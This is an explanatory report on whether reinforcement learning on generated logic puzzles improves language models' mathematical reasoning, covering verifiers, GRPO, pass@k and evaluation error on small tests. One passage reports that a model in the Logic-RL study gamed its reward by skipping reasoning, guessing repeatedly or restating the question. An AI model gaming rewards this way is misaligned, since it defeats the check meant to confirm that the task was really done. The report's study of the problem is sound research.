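# Does reinforcement learning on synthetic puzzles improve reasoning elsewhere, and what do ARC-AGI results show?

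## Puzzle suites, verifiable rewards and the meaning of transfer

A large language model acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Much of its later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, the attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program scores the attempt by checking the answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most RLVR has used mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases. Puzzles such as Sudoku suit the method at least as well, because a program can both generate them and check the answers.

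Several research groups have built puzzle suites, which are collections of puzzle types that each have a generator (a program that makes new instances) and a verifier (a program that checks answers). Some of these groups report that after training on puzzles alone, a model also scores higher on tests that look nothing like the puzzles, mainly competition mathematics. If the effect is real and the puzzles caused it, then artificial exercises that are easy to produce can improve reasoning in general, but neither condition is easy to establish.

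ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the first versions, the system has to infer the rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The designers meant each task to be new to the test-taker, so a puzzle-trained model's score is some evidence of whether the training improved its ability to adapt or only the skills it practised.

### A puzzle type as a pair of programs

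In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a language model on just under 5,000 of these puzzles and give an example with two people. Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. A knight's statement has to come out true and a knave's false, and of the four possible assignments only one passes:

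| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's statement | Oliver's statement | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | false | false | no |
| knight | knave | true | true | no, a knave has told the truth |
| knave | knight | false | true | yes |
| knave | knave | true | false | no |

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a short program to generate such puzzles. The program takes a random seed, the number of people, the maximum number of parts in a statement, and the maximum depth to which statements can nest. It then draws a random statement for each person. In the simplest statements, a person claims that someone is lying or telling the truth, and the program builds longer ones with "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". It throws out a few useless cases, such as a person who claims to be lying. Next, a solver checks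 every assignment of knights and knaves, as the table does, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one assignment works. Finally, the program adds names and English phrasing.

The three numbers set the difficulty. Going from two people to eight raises the number of possible assignments from 4 to 256, and language models solve fewer of the larger puzzles. Before any puzzle training, the model that Xie, Gao and colleagues started from, a 7-billion-parameter member of Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 49 percent of puzzles with two people, 11 percent with five and 1 percent with eight.

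Checking an answer takes even less code, since the generator has already stored the solution. In *Logic-RL*, the verifier first checks that the model has put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its conclusion between another, and gives 1 point if it has and −1 if it hasn't. It then gives 2 points for a fully correct conclusion, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for one it cannot read. The format rules are strict because, under earlier, looser rules, the model found ways to get reward without reasoning through the puzzle. It skipped the reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or filled the reasoning space with a restatement of the question, and the researchers tightened the rules each time.

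Other puzzles need no stored solution. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sudoku generator that blanks out cells in a completed grid. Its verifier only tests whether each row, column and box obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid filling, of which there may be several, and nobody has to write a Sudoku solver. When checking an answer is easier than finding one, models can train on problems harder than any that the people or models behind the suite could solve themselves. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole collection on this asymmetry, pairing each question with a verifier rather than the stored answer used in older datasets. Where checking is no easier than solving, the verifier can still use ordinary computation. For example, one *RESYN* puzzle asks for the path with the lowest total across a grid of numbers, and a few lines of code find the true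 minimum and compare it with the model's answer.

A second neural network trained to grade answers can replace a rule-based check. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that made RLVR famous, avoided such graders for reasoning problems because heavy training tends to produce answers that they wrongly accept. A program is harder to fool, but it can still contain mistakes. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, had to repair Enigmata, a widely used suite of 36 puzzle families, before training on it. They found stated rules that did not match the verifier, verifiers that accepted only one of several valid solutions, and sliding puzzles that nobody had checked for solvability. Such bugs penalise correct reasoning thousands of times during training. After the clean-up, 35 families remained.

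### One training step

The commonest way of turning verifier scores into learning is group relative policy optimization, GRPO for short, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model produces a group of complete attempts, and the verifier gives each one a reward. Every attempt then receives an advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

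advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts one puzzle eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With k right answers among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages of the two right attempts add up to the same size as those of the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign. A right attempt gets a larger advantage when right attempts are rarer, so if only one of the eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65.

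The procedure then changes the model's weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Training can separate the two only through repetition over many groups. To prevent abrupt changes, the procedure caps how much any single update can exploit a shift in probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek-AI trained for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 attempts on each of 32 questions, or 512 attempts, per step.

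GRPO saves computation by comparing each attempt with the mean of the group of attempts on the same problem. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, compares each attempt with a prediction of how well the model should do, which requires training a second network of comparable size.

The drawback is that the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that are all wrong or all right. Every reward then equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, and the procedure treats the advantages as zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update a problem contributes is the difference between the average direction of its right attempts and that of its wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. The multiplier is 0.5 when half the attempts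 succeed, 0.33 when one in eight does, and 0 when all succeed or all fail.

If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For the knights and knaves puzzles above, if we assume for simplicity that all puzzles of one size are equally hard, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight are unanimous at a 49 percent success rate. At a 1 percent success rate, about 92 in a hundred are, and in nearly all of those every attempt is wrong. The problem also occurs in mathematics. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44 percent of groups of eight are wasted.

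Some training rewards give credit for format as well as for correct answers. When every attempt is wrong but some follow the required format, those attempts get a higher reward and the model learns the format. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the steep early rise in its training curves to this effect, which is a reason to distrust training curves as evidence of better reasoning.

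Some puzzle studies use alternatives to plain GRPO. Xie, Gao and colleagues chose a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, which beat GRPO in their comparison. Two other groups, Zeng and colleagues and He and colleagues, used *DAPO* (2025), a GRPO variant that keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems the model solves on some attempts but not others. It discards the remaining problems, but only after the model has spent computation attempting them.

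### Keeping the puzzles at the right level

It is more efficient to pose problems of the right difficulty from the start, and a puzzle generator, unlike a fixed list of exam questions, can adjust the difficulty. Zeng and colleagues start each puzzle type at the easiest level and add a harder one whenever the model gets at least 90 percent right at the current top level. They compared this with fixed settings on two simple tasks, sorting a list and multiplying two numbers. When they trained on only the easiest levels, the share of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others fell to zero once it had mastered those levels. A very wide range of levels always included some useful problems, but far fewer at any moment than the adaptive method, and scores were lower both on the task itself and on puzzle types the model had not trained on. Even a well-chosen fixed setting would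 not suit a whole suite, since after 400 steps of joint training on 256 puzzle types, some were still at level 0 and others had reached level 12.

Stojanovski and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones as the model improved. Even on the longest words, it did better than a model trained on all lengths from the start. A higher difficulty setting can also make a puzzle longer without making it harder. To exclude such puzzles, He and colleagues dropped any type on which a solver's success rate did not fall significantly as the setting rose. *SynLogic* (2025) sets its highest and lowest difficulty by experiment. At the highest setting, strong reasoning models still solve some puzzle at least once in ten attempts. The lowest is the first setting at which ordinary chat models fail at least half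 the time.

Sometimes even the easiest setting is too hard, or the model reasons in a form that the verifier cannot read. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked answers, often written by a stronger model. Because SFT supplies the right answers, the model doesn't have to find one by luck before it can start learning. *SAT-RL* (2026) describes using SFT on 1,260 solver-checked puzzles as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI skipped this step for R1-Zero, which went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero became a strong reasoner, but its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek-AI also trained R1, which imitated thousands of readable examples before reinforcement learning.

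It is less clear whether puzzle training needs such a start. Xie, Gao and colleagues compared a model trained only to predict text with a version already trained to follow instructions. The training curves were nearly identical, and the instruction-trained version scored slightly higher on the final test. They call the head start a bonus and not a necessity. It also makes gains harder to explain, because when a study trains a model to imitate worked answers before applying reinforcement learning, a better mathematics score might come from either stage.

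### Why puzzles, and what researchers want from them

Language models aren't needed to solve Sudoku, since an ordinary program does it faster and without mistakes. Zeng and colleagues compare their puzzles to long multiplication, which schools teach despite calculators so that pupils learn the procedure. Researchers hope that a model trained on puzzles will learn habits it can use elsewhere, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking intermediate results and backing out of dead ends. Xie, Gao and colleagues saw similar habits develop during training. Over the first thousand training steps, their model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 2,000, and it began to re-examine its reasoning and try alternatives, though no training example had shown it how.

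Puzzle generators also make training problems easier to supply. Good problems with reliable answers are expensive. DeepMath-103K, a respected set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, cost roughly $138,000 and took roughly 127,000 GPU hours to produce, according to figures cited by Zeng and colleagues. A model also gains little from further passes through a fixed set once it has mastered the problems it can. A generator can keep producing new problems at almost no cost, and no human has to write the answers. But the supply is limited for some puzzles. Eight-person knights and knaves puzzles have about 10²⁴ versions at the usual settings, but the two-person puzzle has so few that Xie, Huang and colleagues could find only 200 training examples, compared with 1,000 for every other size.

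Models memorise puzzles, so they need to be tested on new ones. Xie, Huang and colleagues used SFT to train two models on knights and knaves, then altered the training puzzles slightly, for instance by replacing one person's statement. In some runs on eight-person puzzles, about half of the training puzzles were ones the model solved as given but failed after a small change. That kind of success is easy to mistake for skill on a fixed benchmark, but a researcher with a puzzle generator can make a new test in seconds. The models also improved on puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles of other sizes, so a model can memorise puzzles and still gain skill.

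Suites have grown quickly because of these advantages. *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) covers seven puzzle types, Reasoning Gym more than 100, and RLVE-Gym 400. Zeng and colleagues wrote the RLVE-Gym puzzle types by hand, after trying language models and finding the models' questions ambiguous and their verifiers fragile. A few months later, He and colleagues got usable puzzle types from a language model by filtering heavily. The model wrote eight candidates for each of about 100 keywords, and 418 passed.

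### How far is far?

Transfer here means a change in score, caused by the training, on tasks outside the training set. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the training caused the change. Even when the cause is certain, transfer covers very different achievements, so it helps to order them by how far the test tasks are from the training tasks.

| Distance | Example of training | Example of test |
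|---|---|---|
| New instances | five-person knights and knaves | other five-person puzzles |
| Harder instances | three to seven people | eight people |
| New type, same family | several kinds of logic puzzle | a logic puzzle of a kind held back |
| Another family | logic puzzles | problems about graphs |
| External benchmark | any puzzle suite | a test that others wrote for another purpose, such as a mathematics competition |

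Success on new instances shows that the model did not merely store answers. It is the least one should ask.

Harder instances test whether the model has learned a method that scales. *PUZZLES* (Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2024) proposed this test for ordinary game-playing agents before puzzle training of language models became common. Agents train on small boards of 40 puzzle types and are tested on larger ones to see whether they have found the underlying algorithm. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained on puzzles with three to seven people and tested on puzzles with eight, where accuracy rose from 1 percent to 67. The gain is large, but the eight-person puzzles differ little from the training puzzles, since they have the same rules and only one more person to track. Accuracy also falls smoothly with size, from 91 percent at six people to 80 at seven and 67 at eight.

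Gains are smaller when the test puzzles are of a new type, with different rules. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. The algebra score rose by 11.7 percentage points. The games score rose from 0 to 3.3 percent, which is only one or two puzzles on a 50-problem test, too few to support their suggestion that training had created a new ability. Training on one category also improved scores in others. For example, training on logic tasks raised the score on graph problems from about 20 percent to 29 percent.

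Whether a puzzle counts as a new type or a new family depends on who classifies it. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of their 400 puzzle types at random and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. All four models they tried did better on the 50 held-out types when trained on more types. This is good evidence that variety helps where more instances of one puzzle would not. But a random draw from a large suite will leave closely related puzzles in both the training and held-out sets, so the result sits somewhere between the third distance and the fourth.

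Most claims about general reasoning rest on external benchmarks, because the people who built the training suite then don't choose the test. An external benchmark can still cover the same subject as the training. Stojanovski and colleagues, for example, train on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry and test on standard mathematics benchmarks. Xie, Gao and colleagues instead train on knights and knaves puzzles and test on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Their test is also out-of-domain, meaning it differs in kind from anything in the training, so only this second design tests whether puzzles improve reasoning elsewhere.

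The papers obscure these differences by using "out-of-distribution" for different kinds of tests. *Logic-RL* applies the term to eight-person puzzles, which have one more person than those used in training. *RLVE* applies it to the 50 held-back types, and *SAT-RL* to a different puzzle suite. Because *Logic-RL* had already used the term for the larger puzzles, it calls the mathematics competitions "Super OOD".

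## How generalisation of reasoning is measured

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Its test score depends on luck, how many attempts it gets, and which problems are on the test. Evidence of transfer is a difference between two such scores, so interpreting it requires knowing how large a difference chance can produce and, if the difference is real, what kind of improvement it reflects.

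### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that almost always fails a problem on its first attempt may still solve it when given more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, pass@32, the probability that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 percent, and pass@256 is over 99 percent.

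Nobody can observe p directly. Researchers sample n attempts at each problem and count the right ones, c. Putting c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard estimator comes from the same paper:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that are all wrong. Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5, whereas the shortcut gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. The estimator is correct on average for any n of at least k. But when n equals k, it can only be 0 or 1 for each problem, so a pass@k curve is least reliable at its largest k.

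### What pass@k reveals about new ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used large values of k, the number of attempts per problem, to test whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. If it does, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with hundreds of attempts. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics, giving both the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models matched them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and solved more beyond that point.

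In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. This is elicitation, often called sharpening in this literature. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked answers beat its base model at every k, so pass@k can detect when training expands the range of problems a model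 can solve.

The paper's results are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. After 150 steps, the models trained with each of the six algorithms tested had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The margins were small, about five problems or fewer, but they don't fit the claim that RLVR always narrows what a model can solve.

The main objection is that a large k rewards lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing uniformly at random would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version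 trained by RLVR. The base model caught up as before when only answers counted, but when reasoning counted too, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Another language model judged the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. It checked each solution several times, and the researchers reviewed some of its verdicts by hand, but it does make mistakes.

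Yue and colleagues had anticipated the guessing problem. They read each model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the base model had a sound solution for five of the six they could judge. These samples are small, and the AIME check doesn't contradict what Wen and colleagues found, because it used a 7-billion-parameter model and theirs was larger. The programming results are stronger evidence against guessing. A program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to write by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones on programming problems in the same way, so guessing can't be the whole explanation, although it does inflate large-k scores on AIME.

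Work from 2026 has shifted the argument towards which problems a model gains and loses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in ordinary RLVR training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the total fell. A few of the new successes may be luck, because a model with a 1-in-256 chance of solving a problem on each attempt still fails all 256 attempts 37 percent of the time. In a second, more persuasive experiment, they updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed, penalising the wrong attempts directly because plain GRPO would learn nothing from them. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

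Much of the drop in pass@256 came late in training, when pass@1 barely improved. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only rarely. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and on these problems all eight are nearly always wrong, so training almost never rewards a correct solution. Updates from easier problems change the same weights and can erase the rare solution. Zhou tested this by holding the model close to its base version on such problems while training normally on the rest. Over three training runs, this beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k at large k.

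Adding a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve more reliably. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and found that ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then trained each base model on a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The teacher supplied something the models lacked, so the gain is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone would have found it.

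These results favour a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' claim, in which ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable and sometimes adds a few new ones while losing others. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a similar consensus, in which the outcome depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Most of this evidence comes from models trained and tested on mathematics. The puzzle-only experiment on the open model OLMo 3, described under "What a model carries over from puzzles to mathematics", is more relevant to this report. If training on puzzles made a model's existing mathematical solutions more reliable, that would still count as transfer, but it would be a more modest result than teaching the model new mathematics.

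### The error on a thirty-question test

Some of the numbers in this dispute are based on very few problems. On AIME 2025, Yuan and colleagues found that pass@256 fell from 53.3 to 46.7 percent after GRPO training, or from 16 problems to 14.

Each year's AIME, as researchers usually use it, has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. The standard error measures how far a model's score typically falls from the score it would get on an unlimited number of similar questions. With one attempt per question, accuracy p and N questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/N). At 30 percent accuracy on 30 questions, it is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or 8.4 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 14 to 46 percent.

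Averaging several attempts at each question removes only part of the error, because the score depends on which questions were chosen as well as on random variation in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures these two sources separately. In an invented example, a model might always solve 6 of the 30 questions, solve another 6 half the time, and never solve the other 18. Its expected score is 30 percent. With one attempt per question, random variation in the answers contributes a standard error of 4.1 points and the choice of questions contributes 7.3, which combine to 8.4 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Unlimited attempts would still leave the 7.3 points from the choice of questions, since another set of 30 could include more that the model can solve.

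With 64 attempts at each question, the model in the example produces 1,920 answers. Treating them as 1,920 separate questions gives a standard error of about 1 point, when the true figure is still about 7.3. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, reports that standard errors that allow for repeated attempts can be more than three times as large as those that don't. The problem seems common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found in 2026 that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

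### Comparing two models on the same questions

The trained model and its base model answer the same questions, so a hard set of questions lowers both scores. The margin of error on a single score therefore overstates the uncertainty of a comparison between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between the models on each question, which removes much of the effect of question difficulty.

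When each model attempts each question once, the test counts only the questions that exactly one model solves, because the others don't show which model is better. If training made no difference, each model would be equally likely to be the one that solved any of these questions. Suppose the base model solves 9 of 30 questions and the trained model solves 12, a rise from 30 to 40 percent, with 8 solved by both. The trained model alone then solves 4 questions, and the base model alone solves 1. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 37.5 percent of the time, so the ten-point gain is weak evidence of any improvement.

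By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Five wins and no losses would fall just short, at 6.25 percent, but six wins and no losses would be significant, at about 3 percent. With one attempt per question, a model therefore has to gain at least 20 points on AIME for the improvement to be significant by this test.

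Extra attempts do help here, because each question then yields a difference between two success rates, which is much more precise than a difference between two single answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, pairing leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and pairing plus averaging over many attempts reduces it to 1 or 2. For similar models, the errors would be a little over twice as large on a test of 30 questions. Even with pairing and averaging, a gain of 3 or 4 points on AIME could therefore easily be noise, though the same gain across several hundred problems might be reliable. None of these calculations covers the randomness of training, which only repeated training runs can measure.

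### Seeds, prompts and settings

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. The same model's scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on another competition set with 40 questions. Averaging ten runs made the estimates much steadier, and the researchers recommend at least that many for small tests.

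Settings that papers often mention only in passing also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8 points. A low limit on answer length cut off long solutions before the model reached a conclusion, and instruction-trained models did worse when questions lacked the formatting used in their training. If a paper copies the base model's score from an earlier publication and measures only its own model, the gain it reports may come from a difference in settings.

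The researchers then retested published models under one procedure. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to a small model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. One group had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for its Open-RS models. In the retest, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7 percent for the starting model. DeepScaleR was the only model from that starting point to show large gains across benchmarks. It scored 37.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 30.3 percent on AIME 2025, compared with 28.7 and 22.3 percent for the starting model.

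Reinforcement learning helped more when models had not already learned to reason by imitation. After RLVR, one Qwen mathematics model's score rose from 64.3 to 79.4 percent on MATH500 and from 20.7 to 28.0 percent on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7 to 8.8 percent on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret the difference between the two AIME results as overfitting to the older test. Contamination is another possibility, discussed in "Test questions already seen in training". Gains in puzzle studies are therefore more convincing when they appear on more than one year's competition.

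They also looked for the large-k decline that Yue and colleagues described and found no consistent sign of it at k = 5 and k = 10. Those values are probably too small for a conclusive test, because the base models in the earlier study often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points at k = 1 to 0.6 at k = 5 and 0.2 at k = 10, which is what sharpening would produce. The lead of a model trained by imitation instead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

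### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

A reliable gain on a competition still leaves open what the model learned, since the competition mixes many kinds of problem and nobody knows exactly which ones the base model saw during its original training. Sun, Hu and colleagues, in *OMEGA*, built a benchmark that controls the relation between training and test problems. Its 40 generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, and programs compute the answers. The benchmark separates three kinds of generalisation:

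| Kind | Training problems | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: harder instances | Count certain rectangles in an octagon | Count them in a twelve-sided polygon |
| Compositional: combined skills | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative: new strategies | Count five-letter words from a given stock of letters, case by case | Count words of length n from n − 1 copies each of three letters |

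The last test problem needs a new strategy because going through the cases, as in training, becomes impractical as n grows. It is far easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which the stock of letters doesn't allow. This gives 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 1,000 problems in each setting. To test whether learning carried over to harder problems, they trained on the two easiest levels and tested on higher ones. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns what, accuracy rose from 30 to 91 percent at the trained levels and to 83 percent at harder ones. Accuracy on geometry rose 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at harder ones. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3 percent even when training included levels 1 to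 4. Training on easy problems can teach a method that also works on harder ones, but how well it carries over depends heavily on the subject.

Training helped less with combining skills. It raised accuracy on one geometry skill, working with rotated polygons, from 13 to 69 percent, but accuracy on problems that required two trained skills typically rose by less than 6 points. The best pairs gained 7.5 to 15 points, and the gain shrank or vanished when the researchers replaced one or both of the trained skills with a neighbouring one.

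Training hardly improved accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy, and accuracy afterwards was often 0 percent. In one setting it rose by 10 points, but the model's written reasoning showed that it had used the familiar method on test problems easy enough to solve that way. In another, on the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar problems but lowered it by 30 points on the test problems, where the untrained model had scored 70 percent. Training had apparently led the model to use the practised method instead of a better one it already had.

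These results come from small models trained on a narrow set of problems, and training on hundreds of puzzle types might make models more flexible. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a large gain on harder puzzles of the same type predicts much about performance in competition mathematics, where a solver often has to combine methods or find an unfamiliar one.

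## Do puzzle-trained models get better at mathematics?

In most published studies, models score higher on mathematics tests after training on puzzles, with gains of one point to more than ten. The gain depends heavily on how much training the model already had. Few studies compare puzzles with any other kind of training.

The studies test two different claims. Some train a model only on puzzles and test whether it gets better at mathematics. Others add puzzles to mathematics training and test whether the mix works better than mathematics alone. Either claim can be true without the other. Training on puzzles alone might raise mathematics scores only by getting the model to write out longer reasoning. Mathematics problems would do that too, so adding puzzles to them would not help. Or puzzles might improve a mix only because the model had run out of mathematics problems it could learn from,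 in which case any fresh problems would have helped as much.

### Puzzles alone

The earliest of these studies is *Logic-RL*, the knights and knaves experiment. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model on these puzzles alone for 3,600 steps, then tested it on four years of AIME and two years of the AMC, the easier contests that qualify students for AIME. Accuracy rose by 125 percent on AIME and 38 percent on the AMC.

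Those are relative gains, and the paper shows the underlying scores only as curves on a graph. A 125 percent rise could take a model from 4 to 9 percent or from 8 to 18. In two later studies, a closely related Qwen model scored 6.3 and 9.8 percent on AIME 2024. From a similar starting score, the rise would be 8 to 12 points. Four years of AIME is a better test than the usual single year, and chance alone would rarely produce a gain that large on 120 questions. But Xie, Gao and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on mathematics or anything else, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the puzzles rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

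The researchers did examine one other explanation, that longer answers caused the improvement. In one run, accuracy on the puzzles rose while answers became slightly shorter. In another, answers kept getting longer but accuracy stayed flat. However, the two runs also differed in their settings and puzzle difficulty, and the comparison covered only puzzles, so it doesn't establish whether length explains the mathematics gain.

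*LogicPuzzleRL* adds six games to knights and knaves: Sudoku, magic squares, nonograms (pictures worked out from number clues), cryptarithms (sums with letters in place of digits), zebra puzzles, and a task of deciding whether a graph is connected. The researchers trained one model on each game and one on all seven with GRPO, rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as final answers. The average score across seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5 to 48.2 percent for the model trained on all the games.

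All of that gain comes from three tests. The score on the 2024 Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, rose from 33.0 to 47.3 percent. The AMC score rose from 47.5 to 55.0, or three more questions, and the AIME score from 13.3 to 20.0, or two more. The Gaokao scores are consistent with 13 more correct answers on a 91-question test, so that gain is harder to dismiss than the other two. The other four scores changed by 2.2 points or less, and three of them fell. The average also gives AIME's 30 questions as much weight as the far longer GSM8K, where the score fell from 92.3 to 91.6.

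*LogicPuzzleRL* reports the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty. The test scores roughly agree, since they fell slightly on the easy GSM8K and the hard OlympiadBench but rose on the AMC and the Gaokao. But any small, general improvement would produce this pattern, because a model can't gain much on problems it already solves nearly every time, and a slight rise in skill seldom lets it solve problems far beyond its level. The pattern is therefore little evidence of an effect specific to puzzles.

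The single-game models offer a partial check on *Logic-RL*. The model trained on knights and knaves answered six AIME questions correctly, up from four, and its AMC score did not change. Training on nonograms gave the highest average of the single-game models, 46.8 percent. Training on zebra puzzles gave the lowest, 44.0 percent, which is below the untrained model's average.

*SynLogic* uses 35 puzzle types and starts from base models, which have learned only to predict text. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 16,000 easier puzzles, leaving out eight types that this model could not learn. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 33,000 harder puzzles from all 35 types. None of the training data came from mathematics sets, though a few puzzles involve arithmetic. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from these models with the percentage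 from Alibaba's instruction-trained versions of the same base models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.3 | 64.6 | 30.0 |
| 7B after puzzles | 10.0 | 71.8 | 55.0 |
| 7B instruction-trained | 6.3 | 76.4 | 52.5 |
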